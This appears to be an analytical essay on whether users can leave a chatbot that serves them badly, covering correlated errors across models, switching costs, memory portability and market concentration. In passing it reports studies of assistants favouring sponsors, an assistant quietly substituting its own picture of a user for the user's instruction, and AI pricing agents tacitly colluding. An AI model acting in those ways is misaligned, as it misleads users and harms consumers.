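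An open-weight model needs no stored information about its users, and A could run one at home without telling any company about a dying father. A could also begin each conversation by asking for advice based on Catholic teaching, which reveals far less than years of stored chats. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model which group to speak for brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions. Current models probably follow such instructions better, but A would still have to explain the family's circumstances in each conversation.

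## Checking that the alternatives really differ

In the example with nine platforms, A could choose from eight other chatbots, but all of them ran the same model. Real providers mostly train their own models, but those models may still not differ in ways that matter to A. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Later work extends the term to separate models that make the same mistakes. In a monoculture, premise 2 of the switching argument can be false no matter how many brands are on sale. The market alignment condition is also likely to fail, because rivals that share a bias cannot offset it.

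### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of shared rejection. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share that would fail everywhere if the systems' failures were independent:

ratio = *P*(all *k* systems fail) / [*P*(system 1 fails) × … × *P*(system *k* fails)]

If three systems each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are independent, we should expect all three to reject 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of applicants. If they all reject 25%, the ratio of observed to expected rejections is 2. A ratio below 1 means that the systems tend to make up for each other's rejections.

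Average error rates cannot show whether the alternatives fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, so each has a 20% error rate. If all three reject the same two, those two have no job, and the ratio of the observed rate of rejection by all three to the rate expected if their errors were independent is 0.2/0.008 = 25. If each company rejects a different two, every candidate still has two companies to go to, and the ratio is 0.

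The ratio's maximum depends on how often each system fails. If three systems each reject half of the applicants, the ratio can't exceed 4, because at most half of the applicants can be rejected by all three. So the raw share of cases in which every system fails matters too. If five chatbots each fail A on 80% of moral questions, independently of each other, the ratio is a reassuring 1, but A still gets no fitting answer to about a third of the questions.

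*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model for the position compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. On average the models recommended against 42% of applications, which the study counts as rejection because employers rarely look at those applicants again. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 1 in 25 were rejected for all ten, compared with the roughly 1 in 6,000 expected if each rejection were an independent event with a 42% probability.

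That baseline is rough, since some positions are more selective than others and some people suit few jobs. But when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. Applicants would still have to send 25 applications each to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The way pymetrics works helps to explain this. Twelve of its games are the same for every position, and it reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once is judged on the same results by the next employer. Also, 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where assuming that firms decided independently predicted the pattern of rejections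 very accurately. The contrast may exaggerate the effect of shared software, because the earlier experiment used invented applicants, who probably differed less in ability than real ones.

### Why separately built models fail together

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of data:

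- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models;
- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard;
- the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

Good models agree whenever both are right, so for the leaderboards the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

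When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for those factors. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

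This is discouraging for A, who wants a chatbot that both fits and is good at tax returns. The study's models are now old, but its finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer ones to diverge.

Shared training data is one likely cause. *Picking on the Same Person* found that sharing data reliably increased shared failure. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed results, which depended largely on how developers adapted it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why adding models may not help. Suppose several lenders train their models on one random sample of 1,000 people, and a group of good borrowers makes up 0.1% of the population. The probability that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sample misses the group, every model may reject all of its members, however many lenders there are.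 A sample of 7,000 cuts the probability of missing the group to about 0.09%. If the models instead fail because of random choices made during training, training again on the same data can help.

The text that chatbots learn from includes plenty of Catholic teaching. A user from a small religious community with few writings online has more reason than a Catholic user to worry that a new provider's chatbot will have the same gap in its training text as the old one.

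Developers also use similar methods in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after this stage. For each of 76 occupations they created ten vacancies, each with two plausible candidates, and asked every model 20 times whom to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

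| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates excluded, overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If each model had independently been equally likely to favour either candidate, the exclusion rate would have been about 1.1%. The actual rate was about 5 times that before post-training and 16 times that after it.

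Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer wants. Age accounted for most of the gaps between groups. After post-training, models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older candidates. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so Bone and colleagues could trace the change in that model. Its bias against older candidates roughly doubled during training on example answers.

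These models are small and open, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and the researchers chose them partly because each fits on a single graphics processor. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison for leading closed models, because earlier versions of those models are not public. The invented profiles were also much shorter than real CVs.

### A dispute about the baseline

Models can fail together without having any flaw in common. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each model has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each is right half the time, so the simple baseline is 25 shared failures. But both will fail on about 41 questions, 1.6 times the baseline, only because some questions are harder than others.

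*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that estimates of monoculture depend heavily on whether the baseline allows for such differences in difficulty. Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors. The new paper reanalyses the same two leaderboards with a baseline from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. With this baseline, correlations between models shrink considerably, and some turn slightly negative.

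Jo and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions in it as hard and attributes the shared failure to their difficulty. For this reason, they do not conclude that monoculture is an illusion. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether there is real monoculture among the models on Helm, but on Hugging Face they find clusters of similar models that seem to reflect who built them, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. They advise justifying a baseline by theory, testing several, and including as varied a set of models as possible.

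If every chatbot fails A, premise 2 is false whether they share a blind spot or the question is hard for any system, but the explanation affects the remedy. Another provider with different training data could correct a shared blind spot, but would probably still struggle with a hard question. Difficulty is also a doubtful explanation for moral disagreements. If every chatbot gives the majority's answer about assisted dying, the providers may all have trained their models to start from moral views other than A's, even if answering from A's point of view would not be hard.

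### How far leading models differ in values

Models that make the same mistakes in exams may still have different values. Leading models differ in some ways that matter to users, such as how often they recommend a sponsor's flight or favour their own makers. So how similar two systems are in one kind of behaviour doesn't show how similar they are in another.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied how far users can move a model away from the values its vendor built in. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama both before and after alignment training. The models chose between two options in 20 business scenarios involving matters such as physical safety, honesty and autonomy. Park then added context that could justify the other option, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors. Alignment training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation,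 and GPT and Claude were about as rigid or more so.

Park also calculates how much flexibility a reversal requires. If a model normally chooses an option with probability *p*, the smallest change that brings it to an even split, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, is −½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]. This is 0.51 for *p* = 0.9, 1.61 for *p* = 0.99 and 2.76 for *p* = 0.999, so a model that almost always gives the same advice is much harder to shift than one that usually does.

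Park asked models to rank the interests of different stakeholders and found that alignment training had changed the order of the models' priorities without making them neutral. An organisation that adopts a model therefore also adopts some of its vendor's priorities, and better prompts may not remove them.

This makes real differences between vendors more important to A. If A could steer any chatbot towards Catholic teaching, it would hardly matter that they all started from the same view. If chatbots resist steering, one with a different default helps A a lot, while another with the same default adds almost no benefit. Park's experiments cover only two commercial vendors and do not settle how far apart their values are, since rigid systems can have the same values or very different ones.

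To check directly whether the alternatives differ, an evaluator would ask each available system the questions A cares about, several times and with the same background. The evaluator would then count how often all the systems fail by a standard that people who share A's view accept, without considering the number of brands.

### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, challenge the idea that monoculture shuts more people out. They point out that a firm that needs an employee will go down its list until it finds one. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even if the firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may still be hired by the next, because the person the first firm hired is no longer competing.

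They illustrate this with three candidates, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, and two firms that each hire one person in turn. If both firms use the same algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways. Cleo comes last in two of them, so neither firm hires her one time in three.

With separate algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Cleo misses out if the first firm ranks Ana first (2 of its 6 rankings) and the second prefers Ben to Cleo (3 of 6), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Swapping Ana and Ben gives another 6, for a total of 12 out of 36, or again one in three.

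Hedden and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to other versions of the objection:

- **Groups.** One biased algorithm is more likely than ninety algorithms with the same bias. But separate algorithms can shut out a group that none of them ranks last, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the risk to any group is the same under both arrangements.
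- **Repeated exclusion.** Suppose one firm ranks Ana, Ben, Cleo and the other ranks Cleo, Ben, Ana. Ben gets nothing. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben gets nothing again. With a shared algorithm, a new person at the bottom means that a new person misses out.
- **Chances.** Separate algorithms may give more people some chance of a job, but that isn't always fairer. If two candidates deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, then chances of 1 and 0 come closer to this than 0.5 each.

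Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together hold more information about the candidates than one does. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can make worse decisions overall with a shared algorithm even if it is more accurate than each firm's own. A shared algorithm may also keep ignoring an unusual candidate, so nobody finds out how good that candidate is. In simulations, a single algorithm that pooled information from all the separate algorithms performed at least about as well as the separate algorithms did, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical.

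The study of correlated errors supports part of their case. In one simulation, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But when each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. In that market, applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage for people who can't send many applications. It also means that applying elsewhere helps an applicant much less than it would if firms chose at random.

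The switching argument concerns somebody who already knows that a system serves them badly, whereas the three-candidate result describes Cleo's chances before anyone knows the rankings, so the result cannot be used to defend the argument. Suppose Cleo learns that the first firm's algorithm ranked her last. If the second firm uses the same algorithm, she will certainly not get a job there either, but if it uses an unrelated one, she still has an even chance. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Other candidates presumably got those jobs, but Behm still could not avoid the algorithm by applying to another of these employers.

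### When one more approval takes nobody's place

The argument about numbers works best for jobs and college places. Hedden and Raghavan extend it, less convincingly, to loans, since lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three lenders, and each lender turns down half of them. If the lenders decide independently, 125 people get no loan, compared with 500 if they share a model. Hedden and Raghavan can reply that this comparison assumes more loans in the first case, but that assumption may be right, because a lender that sees few acceptable borrowers can put its money into bonds instead. Cohen and colleagues list bank loans among the cases where one shared model can leave a person with no offer at all.

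When the law grants a benefit to everyone who qualifies, a model that wrongly refuses one claimant does not free a place for another. If neighbouring authorities all use that model, the claimant can move house and be refused again because of the same error.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed numbers do not protect people everywhere. For example, every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, though festivals have some incentive to differ. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. In medicine, the value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first. The strict sepsis model described earlier misses 4 cases in 20. A second hospital using the same model would miss the same four, while one using an independent, equally good model would catch about three of them on average.

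Advice is even less like the hiring case, because a chatbot can give A an answer that suits A without denying a suitable answer to anybody else. If every general chatbot starts from the majority's view of assisted dying, people who share A's view lose suitable advice without anybody else gaining any.

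## Checking that users can tell the difference and afford to leave

A chatbot that differs from A's in the right way helps A only if A can tell that it fits better and can switch to it without too much trouble or expense. Premise 3 of the switching argument includes both conditions. Some people know about their chatbot's faults but stay because switching is too much trouble, while others could easily leave but haven't noticed anything wrong.

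A user stays with a chatbot as long as the loss from its poor fit is smaller than the cost of moving to another. Suppose that moving takes three hours, that the user values an hour at $30, and that they look a year ahead. Moving costs them $90, so they leave only if the poor fit costs them more than $7.50 a month. A provider can impose any smaller loss without driving them away. This loss is measured against the best alternative, so it can be small even for someone whom every system serves badly.

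Under the earlier test, a user leaves only if the monthly loss *m* times the months ahead *T* exceeds the cost of moving *c*, or *mT* > *c*. But this assumes the user notices the whole loss. If they notice only a share *s*, they leave only if *smT* > *c*, so the provider can impose a loss of up to *c*/(*sT*) a month without driving them away.

| User | Largest monthly loss that will not drive them away |
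|---|---|
| Needs three hours to move and looks a year ahead | $7.50 |
| The same, but looks only three months ahead | $30 |
| The same as the first, but notices only half of the loss | $15 |
| The same as the first, but already uses a second chatbot and needs half an hour | $1.25 |
| The same as the first, but notices none of the loss | No limit |

New users lose little by choosing a competitor, so a provider that offers everyone the same system has to keep it good enough to attract them, which also benefits existing users. But if a provider tailors its system to each user, it can treat new users well and existing users worse.

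### People who already use a second system

Using several competing services at once, which economists call multi-homing, makes it much easier to leave any one of them. Zou (2026), of the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task, which included coding, personal advice and companionship.

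Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a market in which users switch more easily. The 170 active users who gave complete answers used 2.83 assistants on average, and 17.6% used just one. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are "negligible", since anyone can open another browser tab. But they inferred this from the number of assistants people used and did not measure switching costs directly. They also recruited people through technology forums and professional networks in late 2025, and about four in five respondents used AI almost every day.

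The surveys disagree less than these figures suggest. In both, roughly a fifth of people had only ever tried, or recently used, one assistant. The figures differ because the surveys count use differently. When Zou counted only people's main assistants for each kind of task, the averages for different age groups ranged from about 1.4 to 1.6, far below 2.83. So most users know of an alternative, but more than half rely on one assistant for everything. A second assistant also makes leaving easier only for the tasks it already does. If A uses one chatbot for family matters and another for spreadsheets, the second has no information about A's father.

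Awan and colleagues also asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 43.5% would keep their plan, 21.7% would choose a cheaper one, 20.3% would move to a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools altogether. A price rise is about the easiest loss to notice, but on a $20 plan this one is $5 a month, less than the $7.50 in the example, so it is not surprising that only a fifth would switch.

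Zou's survey gives a rough idea of which faults are bad enough to make people leave. In a series of choices between imaginary plans, respondents on average valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of model training at $2.97. Over a year, these come to about $134, $78 and $36. A user with average preferences who needed $90 worth of time to move would leave over human review, but not over either of the others. If moving took only one hour, the same user would leave over any of the three. People may act differently when the money is real, but a two-hour difference in moving time could plausibly decide whether a provider loses users over sponsored answers.

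### What moving costs

Much of the difficulty of switching comes from losing what the old system remembers. A's chatbot may know which medicines A's father takes, what the family has already discussed and how A likes letters to sound. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this gives the provider power, because the user cannot reconstruct their shared history without the system. They count the work of teaching a new system one's preferences as a switching cost, both psychological and practical. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, compares leaving such an assistant to "a cognitive amputation".

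Both papers are conceptual and offer no measurements, though Brcic suggests some useful ones, such as how long a user needs to get equally good work out of a new system. If stored memory matters this much, the cost of moving grows with use. Suppose every month with a chatbot adds ten minutes, or $5, of future re-teaching. After two years the cost of moving would have risen from $90 to $210, and the provider could impose a loss of $17.50 a month. It could therefore serve long-term users worse than new ones.

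Habit is hard to separate from satisfaction. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had tried another tool first rated it 2.82. They interpret this as evidence that people become anchored to whatever they used first. But people who started elsewhere may have had different needs all along, so the gap probably overstates the effect of habit.

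Emotional attachment to a system is hard to measure in hours. The #Keep4o campaigners believed that their companion existed only on ChatGPT, so even a perfect copy of their chat history would have been of little use to them on another system. Work can also tie people to a system without emotional attachment. Lange points out that someone who has built routines around a tutor or a productivity assistant has also invested in the way it currently behaves. To switch, they may have to rewrite saved instructions, reconnect other software and check that the new system handles familiar jobs correctly.

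One part of the cost of switching services is tiny for an individual. A language model has to process all of a long conversation before it replies. A service that has recently processed the same text can cache the result and charge less to reuse it, but a new service has to process all the text itself. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories to two commercial services that charge developers by the amount of text. With a history of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the first reply from the new service cost about 26 times as much as another reply from the old one.

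At the listed prices, the expensive reply cost only about three US cents. The new service also builds its own cache after the first reply. If the old service had lost its cache, the new one would have been 44% cheaper. A company that moved a million such conversations would pay about $30,000 once. An ordinary subscriber on a flat fee would not see the charge.

### Tools and rights for moving

Providers have started to make it easier for users to switch to them. Google launched an import tool for its Gemini assistant on 26 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways to use it. Users can ask their old chatbot to write out everything it remembers about them and paste the answer into Gemini, or they can download their whole chat history, which may take up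 to a day, and upload the file.

Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises a similar transfer of memories to Claude "in under a minute". However, the company's help page, *Import and export your memory from Claude*, describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Those are the details that matter to A, though A could add them again by hand. The transfer also depends on the old chatbot giving a complete answer when the user asks what it knows. Anthropic's prompt asks the old chatbot to confirm that it has listed everything, but the user has no easy way to check.

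Not everyone can use these tools. In spring 2026, Google's import was not available for work or school accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Anthropic lets members of an organisation's Claude plan export their own chats only if an account owner turns that setting on, and the export leaves out the contents of files they uploaded.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. This clearly helps with the messages A typed, but it is less clear that it covers the conclusions the chatbot drew from them. The law also does not oblige the new company to build a tool that can read the file, so a European user could have a legal right to take their history and still be unable to import it into Gemini. Brcic wants regulators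 to require complete portability of an assistant's memory.

Some researchers expect the remaining effort to disappear. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that people export their data and have their own AI agent use it to personalise services. It concedes that the effort and expense "may exceed what most users are willing to bear", but describes these as temporary engineering problems.

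Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the argument more generally. People stay with a bank or a payroll system largely because leaving means moving records, updating payments and telling everybody who needs to know. An agent can do each of these jobs because each has a clear test of success, and it can run the old and new systems side by side until the new one works. As agents get cheaper, the cost of switching falls towards zero. Agents could also keep a user active on several services at once, so the user would not have to choose between them.

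Catalini and colleagues offer no data on switching, but the argument is plausible for bank accounts. It is weaker for personal chatbots because, as they acknowledge, agents cannot move context that the old provider will not export, and they cannot make other people move too. Accumulated context is much of what A would lose by switching. Providers can also try to block agents from their services. An agent that handles all of A's accounts would soon hold more information about A than any single chatbot does, so even if A could change chatbots easily, changing agents might be hard.

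### Faults that users cannot see

Free and instant switching doesn't help users who see no reason to switch. In the flight-booking tests by Wu, Liu and colleagues, researchers could detect favouritism towards sponsors because they knew which airline was paying and could repeat the same request many times. A traveller sees only one recommendation, which may look sensible. Slanted political or medical advice is even harder to detect, because users often never learn what better advice would have been.

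Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied a case in which users could see the assistant's error. Assistants that remember earlier conversations sometimes act on their picture of a person instead of that person's current request. In an experiment with 360 participants, one version of the assistant wrote a letter of suspension when the user's instruction was to cancel. Of the people who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel.

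Those 11 are the clearest cases, since the others may have come to prefer suspension. The experiment does not show whether people overlooked the change or decided to let it pass. But when the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, and the letters they did send said what they had asked for. A smooth substitution gives users less reason to look elsewhere than open resistance does, because it looks like good service.

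Yang also collected public complaints about assistants. An engineering student reported that a chatbot refused to help choose electrical components while the student was logged in, then gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session. One unverified report proves little, but repeating a request while signed out is an easy way to check whether stored history is affecting the answers. It cannot reveal a slant that affects everyone. Detecting that requires someone to compare different systems on the same questions, publish the results, and repeat the comparison when the models change.

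Such information might change what people do. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's provider trained models on those conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history, using temporary chats or paying for a more private plan. People who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more measures on average than otherwise similar people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a 1-to-5 scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

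Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but that depends on how one compares them. By the same estimates, a person at the top of the concern scale would take about 0.67 more measures than one at the bottom, twice the difference associated with knowing the policy. However, about 80% of users already rate their concern at 4 or 5, so there isn't much room to raise it, while most of them could still learn the policy. We can't tell from the survey whether learning it would make them act, because people who look for privacy settings may discover the policy on the way. The survey also measured privacy precautions rather than switching assistants, which usually takes more effort than deleting a chat.

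Trying a system does not reliably reveal hidden faults either. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou interprets this as trust earned through use, but acknowledges that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to adopt it. Users can learn whether an assistant is clear, quick and good at coding, but they learn much less about whether its advice favours somebody else, so a well-made but slanted assistant could earn the same trust.

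### Leaving in protest

Users find it easier to react to things that make the news. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one possible reason to leave ChatGPT. According to Itdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms*, Anthropic released its import tool just as the Pentagon was sidelining it in favour of OpenAI, after an ethical dispute over Anthropic's models. Anyone who left for this reason was objecting to OpenAI's conduct and may have had no complaint about ChatGPT's answers. They knew what they objected to and could switch to a rival that had just made it easier to bring their memories along. These conditions are close to ideal for exit, although the articles show only why and how people might leave, not how many did.

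The #Keep4o campaigners also knew what was wrong, but no rival could offer them the model they wanted back. Many of them kept using ChatGPT for work and study while they protested, so a provider that looked only at its subscriber numbers could have missed how badly it was serving them. People did not discover a hidden slant by themselves in either episode, so protests like these are weak evidence that users would notice one.

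### When the provider changes the system

The #Keep4o users chose a system that suited them and came to rely on it, and then the provider withdrew it. Lange cites a similar case at the companion app Replika, where active users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their closest human friend. After the company changed the companions' behaviour without announcing it, the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold.

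Lange argues that two duties apply to such changes. One is candour, which requires a developer to disclose important changes in advance, with reasons, so that users can decide whether to stay. A user who agreed to one version of a system has not agreed to another that they don't know about. Candour also applies at the start, because a companion that expresses lasting commitment misleads its user if the developer has made no commitment to keep it running.

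Good faith concerns the developer's reasons for the change. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. It announces the change, explains it, and expects to lose some business. The company doesn't deceive or exploit anyone, but it replaces an assistant that people chose, and perhaps customised, with one that reflects its own idea of how they should use an assistant. Lange thinks this wrongs users unless they have authorised it, even if the company is right about what is good for them. Changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect other people, are different, because no user could reasonably expect the developer to avoid them.

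Requiring authorisation seems too strict for small changes, especially if users can turn them off. Lange partly allows for this by asking developers to consider optional settings and give stronger justifications when they act on their own view of users' welfare. But Lange's distinction between designing a system and redesigning it is useful in A's case. Nozick draws a similar distinction between telling people not to join and telling them to leave. If A chose the chatbot when it gave neutral advice, and the company later revised it because it thought religious users should become more accepting, A would have a complaint that a new user would not.

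The ability to leave limits the damage from such a change but does not remove it. Suppose the revision costs A $10 a month and moving costs $90. Over a year, staying would cost A $120, so A leaves and loses $90. If the revision costs only $5 a month, A stays and loses $60. In general, a well-informed user loses the smaller of the cost of the poor fit and the cost of moving, neither of which they faced before the change.

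Lange's other proposals, which include access to past conversations in a portable form where possible and reasonable notice before a change, would lower that loss. If they cut the time A needs to move from three hours to one, the most A could lose over the year would fall from $90 to $30. They would help the Replika users much less, because those users could have taken every conversation with them and still lost the companion they knew.

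## Measuring how concentrated the market is

Even if A can recognise a better chatbot and switch to it easily, some company has to keep offering one. Small providers may struggle to survive if one company serves nearly everybody. Economists call such a market concentrated, and regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The index is partly named after Albert Hirschman, the economist who distinguished exit from voice.

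### Calculating the index

The index is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

The survey by Zou shows which assistant American AI users mainly relied on in June 2026:

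| Main assistant | Share of users (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.2 | 3,387 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 645 |
| Claude | 7.0 | 49 |
| Copilot | 4.1 | 17 |
| Grok | 1.8 | 3 |
| Meta AI, DeepSeek and Perplexity | 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **98.2** | **4,102** |

The missing 1.8% of users could add at most about 3 points to the index of 4,102. A market of 2.4 equal firms would have about the same index, since 10,000/4,102 ≈ 2.4.

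The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Five equal firms would score 2,000, and six would score 1,667. The market for main assistants scores more than twice the threshold. This is not illegal in itself, because the threshold is for judging mergers. Regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The guideline dates from December 2023, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms that it still shapes American merger review.

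The index depends heavily on what one counts. Zou also asked which assistants people had used at all in the past month, and the answers were much more even: 85.7% had used ChatGPT, 77.4% Gemini, 35.0% Copilot and 34.1% Claude. Rescaled to add up to 100, the figures for all eight assistants give an index of about 1,960, close to that of five equal firms. For coding, where ChatGPT has 39% of main users, Claude 33% and Gemini 15%, the index is between 2,835 and about 3,000. The index for past-month use is a better guide to how many people already know an alternative, but the 4,100 better reflects how few rely on one.

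### Two unlike rivals and ten similar ones

The index doesn't measure what the firms offer. Ten equal providers score 1,000 even if they all give the same biased advice, while two equal providers with opposed biases score 5,000. Yet in the earlier drug example, one drug maker and one insurer were enough to produce honest advice, while a hundred drug makers with the same stake were not.

The small providers that matter most to people with unusual needs also have almost no effect on the index. Suppose Magisterium AI is the main assistant of one user in 10,000. If it closed, the index would change by about a point at most, but A would lose the only system that fits. Mergers raise a similar problem. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so merging Claude and Copilot would add only 2 × 7.0 × 4.1 = 57 points. Regulators would not presume that the merger harmed competition,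 even if the new owner gave both assistants the same values.

An experiment on prices shows how much differences between rivals can matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sell competing products over many rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but nobody told it how customers would respond to prices. Agents instructed to care about long-term profit learned to keep prices high without agreeing to. The index in the table assumes equal shares.

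| Sellers | HHI | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar language-model agents | 5,000 | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 3,333 | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 2,500 | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 2,000 | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 5,000 | 21% |
| A language model and a simpler trial-and-error learner | 5,000 | 2% to 8% |

Adding a third seller raised prices further, and they came close to the competitive level only with a fifth. But prices were lower with two sellers using different kinds of algorithm than with four using similar ones. A difference in model size did not lower prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues also found that prices were only 7% above the competitive level when one of two similar agents had less market data than the other.

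These results come from simulated markets and concern prices rather than values, so they give A no direct evidence about moral advice. They do show that a regulator who looked only at the index would rank the last market in the table among the worst, when it was one of the best for customers.

### Suppliers that rival chatbots share

Rival chatbots often depend on the same companies for chips, computing power or the underlying model. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, which alone puts the index for that market at 8,100 or more. Three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, so its index would be at least 1,825 even if their shares were equal. The figures are three years old, and the OECD leaves open whether such concentration harms competition, since that also depends on how the firms behave.

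Two chatbots can run on the same chips and give A opposite answers about assisted dying, because the chip maker does not decide what they say. But a shared supplier can cause both to disappear together. Suppose two chatbots suit A, and each has a 5% chance of closing in any given year. If the causes are unrelated, both will close in the same year about once in 400 years. If both depend on one cloud company and would close only if it cut them both off, this will happen about once in 20 years.

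A supplier that also competes with its customers has a reason to favour its own products. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could give its own AI products better prices or access to computing power. Bologa also quotes the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who argue that market power in AI "limits entry and variety". Losing variety weakens the case for tolerating misalignment in a single system, even if prices stay low.

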